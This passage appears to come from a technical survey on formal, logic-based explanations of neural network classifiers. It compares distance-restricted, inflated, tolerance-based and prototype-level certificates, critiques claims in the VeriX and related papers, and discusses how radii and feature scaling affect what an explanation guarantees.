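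Izza and Marques-Silva make the same point about categorical features under the l₀ norm, where a radius below 1 prevents any change. This also weakens Wu and colleagues' suggestion, in the original VeriX paper, that their method could reveal a biased diagnosis model by including skin tone in the explanation. If skin tone is a category in the input, it cannot change within an l∞ ball of radius below 1, so the explanation cannot include it. If the input is a photograph, skin tone is spread over many pixels, and a 5% change in brightness is unlikely to turn one skin tone into another.

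The remedy is to let the protected feature take every value in its domain, whatever the radius for the other features. The formal bias test for text takes a similar approach, letting the protected words vary while fixing the rest. Izza and Marques-Silva, in the 2025 version of *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, suggest asking whether a sensitive feature occurs in any explanation. This is a stronger test than checking a single explanation, but the answer is always no if the ball is too small for the feature to change.

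An explanation that fixes some pixels guarantees nothing once those pixels change, so it does not cover changes to the whole input. Wu and colleagues mistakenly suggest that their taxiing result covers modest changes such as differences in brightness due to the weather. A cloud that darkens the picture by 2% also darkens the fixed pixels. The network's estimate may well stay within the tolerance, but this needs a separate proof. An empty explanation would provide one, since all pixels would then be free. A verifier could also check brightness directly by replacing each pixel xᵢ with xᵢ + t and letting t vary from −0.05 to 0.05. The query would then have one free variable instead of one for each of the 1,458 pixels.

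People may also read too much into a feature's absence from either kind of explanation. Its absence shows only that the feature is not needed once the features in the explanation are fixed. In the university admissions example, the explanation {work experience, good grades} leaves out the entrance exam, but the other two explanations of the same decision include it.

A feature can even have a large weight in the model and appear in no explanation. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023), in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, use a model that grades students on a quiz Q, an exam X, homework H and an optional research project R, each marked from 0 to 10:

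> score = the larger of 0.3Q + 0.6X + 0.1H and R.

A score of at least 7 but below 9 earns a B. A student with marks of 5, 10, 5 and 8 has a score of 8. The explanation for this grade is {quiz, project}. The project mark keeps the score from falling below 8, and the quiz mark keeps the weighted sum from rising above 8.5. The exam has the largest weight in that sum, but a lower exam mark would not have changed this student's grade.

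Every explanation for this student must contain both the quiz and the project, because freeing either one can raise the grade to an A. Checking the features in another order would therefore give the same explanation, although the paper says it would give a different one.

### Fixed features must match exactly

Both kinds of certificate require the fixed features to keep their exact values, so with continuous data they are almost useless as rules for other inputs. La Malfa and colleagues measure how widely an explanation applies by the probability that a random input matches its fixed values. If the inputs follow a continuous distribution, this probability is zero for every explanation that fixes at least one feature.

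*Abductive Explanations for Groups of Similar Samples* uses a diagnosis to illustrate the problem. An explanation that fixes a patient's blood pressure at 140.0 mmHg may not hold at 140.1, although the difference could be a measurement error.

Stored images have a finite number of brightness levels, so an exact match is possible. A single background pixel in a digit image is even likely to match, because it is usually completely black. A match on all 181 pixels, including those along the edges of the strokes, is very unlikely. Matches are more likely in text because words often recur, but another text would need the same words in the same positions.

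For continuous data, an unrestricted explanation therefore does not give a rule for other patients, even though it covers a larger region. Like an explanation restricted to a perturbation ball, it describes what would happen if someone altered the free features of this one input, but it allows larger alterations.

### Ranges instead of exact values

An inflated explanation replaces each fixed value with a set of values. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues require that the class stay the same whenever every feature in the explanation takes a value from its set, whatever values the other features take. Each set must contain the original value and be as large as possible given the other sets.

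For the student with a B, one such rule is:

> if Q is between 0 and 6.6 and R is between 7 and 8.8, the grade is B.

The original explanation applied only to students with exactly 5 on the quiz and 8 on the project. The new one covers about 12% of all possible combinations of marks.

To find the ranges, the algorithm starts from an ordinary explanation and takes its features one at a time. It raises the upper limit in small steps, checking after each that the class still holds. When a check fails, it returns to the previous value, then lowers the lower limit in the same way. Moving in steps makes the ranges slightly narrower than they could be. In this example, the quiz mark could be anything below about 6.67 and the project mark anything below 9. For a categorical feature, the algorithm tries adding each of the other values in turn. In the experiments, most features could be inflated, some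 to almost their entire domain.

Widening the interval allowed for one feature can limit how far another's can be widened. Suppose a classifier gives class 1 if x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, both features run from 0 to 1, and the input is (0.8, 0.8). If the algorithm inflates x₁ first, x₁ can fall to 0.2, but x₂ then cannot fall below 0.8. The resulting rule, x₁ ≥ 0.2 and x₂ ≥ 0.8, covers 16% of the input space.

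*Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* offers two improvements. The first replaces the small steps with one optimization problem per limit, whose solution is the nearest value at which the class changes. The second initially gives each feature only part of its possible range, then expands all the ranges again. In the example, if each feature initially gets half of its possible range, x₁ ends up between 0.35 and 1 and x₂ between 0.65 and 1, so the rule covers about 23% of the space.

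On 12 tabular datasets, the second method increased average coverage by as much as 72.6% compared with the first. For linear classifiers, however, six of the datasets showed little or no improvement, and one showed slightly lower coverage. The neural networks were small, with one hidden layer containing as many neurons as the dataset had features (at most 34). On the largest network, the second method took up to two and a half times as long as the first.

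### Choosing the tolerance first

*Abductive Explanations for Groups of Similar Samples* places the limit on the features in the explanation, instead of on the other features as ε does. The user chooses a tolerance δ, and the algorithm looks for a minimal set of features that guarantees the class as long as each one stays within δ of its original value. The remaining features can take any value.

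The experiments used five tabular datasets and networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons. These explanations covered at most 20% to 50% of the volume of inflated ones, depending on the dataset. They took between a quarter and a thirtieth of the time. But on some datasets, fewer than half of the inputs had such an explanation at δ = 0.03, with features scaled from 0 to 1.

If every feature belongs to the explanation, all of them may vary by up to δ, so the guarantee is ordinary robustness in an l∞ ball of radius δ. If the input is not robust at that radius, no smaller set of features can be an explanation either. An explanation with tolerance δ therefore exists exactly when the distance-restricted explanation at the same radius is empty.

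The two ideas can still be combined if the free features have a larger radius than the fixed ones. The two-input network used earlier is robust around (0.6, 0.6) at any l∞ radius below 0.2. At ε = 0.22, one of its explanations is {2}, with x₂ fixed at exactly 0.6. The class also stays the same if x₂ varies by up to 0.1 while x₁ varies by up to 0.22, so the certificate can allow for measurement error in x₂ without reducing the radius for x₁. The paper suggests this combination for finding explanations where none exist otherwise, because limiting the free features makes the guarantee easier to satisfy.

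| Certificate | Features in the explanation | Other features |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | exact values | any value |
| Distance-restricted | exact values | within ε |
| Inflated | computed ranges | any value |
| With tolerance δ | within δ | any value |
| Combined | within δ | within ε |

The same paper extends the method to groups of inputs with the same class, such as several patients with similar records. The algorithm averages the inputs and explains the average. Each feature's tolerance is proportional to how much that feature varies within the group. Explaining 20 inputs this way takes about as long as explaining three.

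The certificate covers inputs close to the average. In the tests, it was not valid for every member of the group, because the members differed from each other by more than the tolerances for which an explanation could be found. The selected features were still informative. On the five real datasets, their importance ranking agreed better with the members' individual explanations than the rankings from LIME or SHAP (another widely used method for scoring features) did. A group explanation is therefore better evidence about which features tend to matter than about any particular patient.

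### Does a restricted explanation explain the decision or only its robustness?

A small linear classifier shows what is at stake. It gives class 1 if

> x₁ + x₂ > 0.85,

with both features between 0 and 1. The input is (0.9, 0.1), so the sum is 1 and the class is 1. Feature 1 contributes nine-tenths of the sum.

Without a perturbation ball, the only explanation is {1}, because fixing x₁ at 0.9 keeps the sum above 0.85 whatever x₂ is. If only x₂ is fixed, at 0.1, a low x₁ changes the class.

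In an l∞ ball of radius 0.08, fixing either feature is enough to guarantee the decision, since the sum then stays at 0.92 or more. If both are free, the sum can fall to 0.84 and the decision can change. The explanations are therefore {1} and {2}, which don't distinguish the feature that contributes 0.9 from the one that contributes 0.1. Inside the ball, only the weights and the distance to the boundary matter, and both features have the same weight.

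A restricted explanation arguably concerns robustness. It identifies features that must stay fixed for the class to remain the same under small changes to the input, and these can be quite different from what produced the class. Two networks that agree inside the ball have the same restricted explanations, even if they use completely different features elsewhere. The explanation is empty when the input is robust, which is often when the network's confidence is highest.

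The unrestricted answer leaves out {2} only because it allows x₁ to fall far below 0.9. Suppose that in real inputs x₁ is never below 0.8, while x₂ can take any value. Fixing either feature is then sufficient, because it keeps the sum at or above 0.9. If neither is fixed, the sum can fall to 0.8. Over all realistic inputs, the explanations are therefore {1} and {2}, the same as in the ball, and the unrestricted answer misses {2} because of inputs that never occur.

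On this view, every explanation explains why the model predicted this class rather than some set of alternatives, and a ball is a legitimate way to define that set. La Malfa and colleagues add that for text, the unrestricted explanation is often uninformative because it is usually the whole input. Restricted explanations can also pick out features that make sense for the task, such as the painted lines on a taxiway.

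Which side is right depends largely on the size of the ball. If it contains only changes that a person would not notice, there is no reason to expect a different class, and the explanation is about robustness. In a loan model, a radius of 0.3 can represent a large difference in income, and the applicant may well want to know whether that difference would have mattered. A restricted explanation is best read as accounting for the decision relative to the changes in the ball, so people need to know what those changes are.

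### Choosing and reporting the radius

Wu and colleagues say that ε is difficult to choose and leave the choice to the user, offering their picture of one digit at many radii as a guide. They also suggest that a suitable ε would keep all counterexamples within the kind of data the network was trained on. A ball around an image cannot ensure this, because it also contains the image with faint static added.

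It is better to base the radius on the source of the changes. If a sensor is accurate to within 2%, an explanation computed with a radius of 2% shows which features must be exact for the decision to stay the same despite the sensor's error in the others. If the radius is chosen to give explanations of a convenient size, that size is meaningless as a finding about the network.

If a feature can change only in steps of some minimum size, a radius below that size permits no change to it, as Izza and Marques-Silva point out for discrete data. The radius of 0.001 used for one CIFAR10 network is below the minimum step for stored images. Such a small radius can still be useful for studying the network as a mathematical function.

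How much a given ε restricts the inputs depends on the norm. Paul, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI*, state that the two kinds of explanation coincide at ε = 1. For pixels scaled to [0, 1], this is true under l∞ but not under l₂. Two images with 784 pixels can be as far apart as √784 = 28 under l₂, so a ball of radius 1 is still a severe restriction.

Feature scaling matters just as much. If blood pressures range from 80 to 200 mmHg and the developer scales them to run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.05 permits a change of 6 mmHg. With a single outlier at 280 mmHg, the same ε would permit a change of 10 mmHg. Tabular explanations should therefore give the permitted change for each feature in its original unit and say which features could not change at all.

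Reporting the largest radius at which the input is still robust also helps. A user can find this radius with a series of ordinary robustness queries. In Izza and Marques-Silva's two-feature example, it is just under 0.695. An explanation at radius 0.7 describes the first way the class can change, while one at a much larger radius may have to rule out many ways.

### Explaining with parts of an image instead of pixels

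The free region can consist of changes to something other than pixels. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, argue that explanations in terms of pixels are at the wrong level for human readers. They explain networks that compare parts of an image with prototypes, which are parts of training images. Such a network turns the image into a grid of vectors, its latent representation. It then measures how similar each vector is to each prototype, keeps the highest similarity for each prototype, and computes the class scores as weighted sums of those highest similarities.

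These networks usually justify a decision by showing the most similar prototypes, but this can be misleading. In one example, a network classifies a bird as a royal penguin, with a score of 115 against 47 for an emperor penguin. The most similar prototype is a royal penguin's beak, with a similarity of 8. Another image could match that beak equally well and also resemble an emperor penguin's beak and neck patch. The network would then classify the image as an emperor penguin, by 137 to 115, even though the most similar prototype would be the same.

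Soria and colleagues instead look for a set of similarities that guarantees the class. Fixing one similarity also limits others. If a vector is at distance 1 from one prototype, which is at distance 5 from another, the vector's distance from the second prototype must be between 4 and 6. The class scores are linear in the similarities, so they can compute the worst case within these limits directly, without a verifier.

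The resulting certificate has no radius and covers every image that produces the fixed similarities, even one whose pixels all differ from the original's. But a person can't tell whether an image qualifies by looking at it, because the similarities can only be computed with the network, and they must again match exactly.

The explanations can also be very long. For ten classes of small photographs, the best method's explanations contained about nine similarities on average. For 200 species of birds, even the best method needed 239 prototypes, and another needed more than 10,000 pairs of image parts and prototypes. Soria and colleagues concede that such explanations are too long for people to interpret. They see this as a finding about the networks, because the ten prototypes usually shown with a decision were enough on average only for handwritten digits.

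Paul and colleagues also use larger units, but in systems that combine an image-recognition network with explicit logical rules. One such system reads two handwritten binary numbers, 000 and 101, and decides that the first is not greater than the second. The leading digit of each number is enough to explain this, because a three-digit binary number that starts with 0 is at most 3 and one that starts with 1 is at least 4. Only these two digits need a pixel explanation, which can be of either kind. With the restricted kind, their images must stay within their balls, but the other four digits can be anything.

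None of these guarantees covers whether people understand the explanations correctly. Wu and colleagues judge their pictures by their own intuition, and La Malfa and colleagues assume that short explanations are easier to interpret. Soria and colleagues cite one study in which people could interpret prototypes and another that questioned how much existing explanation methods help people in practice. Results about prototypes may not apply to sufficient sets, whose meaning depends on inputs the reader never sees. Researchers could test understanding directly by giving people an explanation with its radius and asking which of several altered inputs are certain to keep their class. This would detect mistakes such as thinking that a 5% guarantee covers a darker picture.
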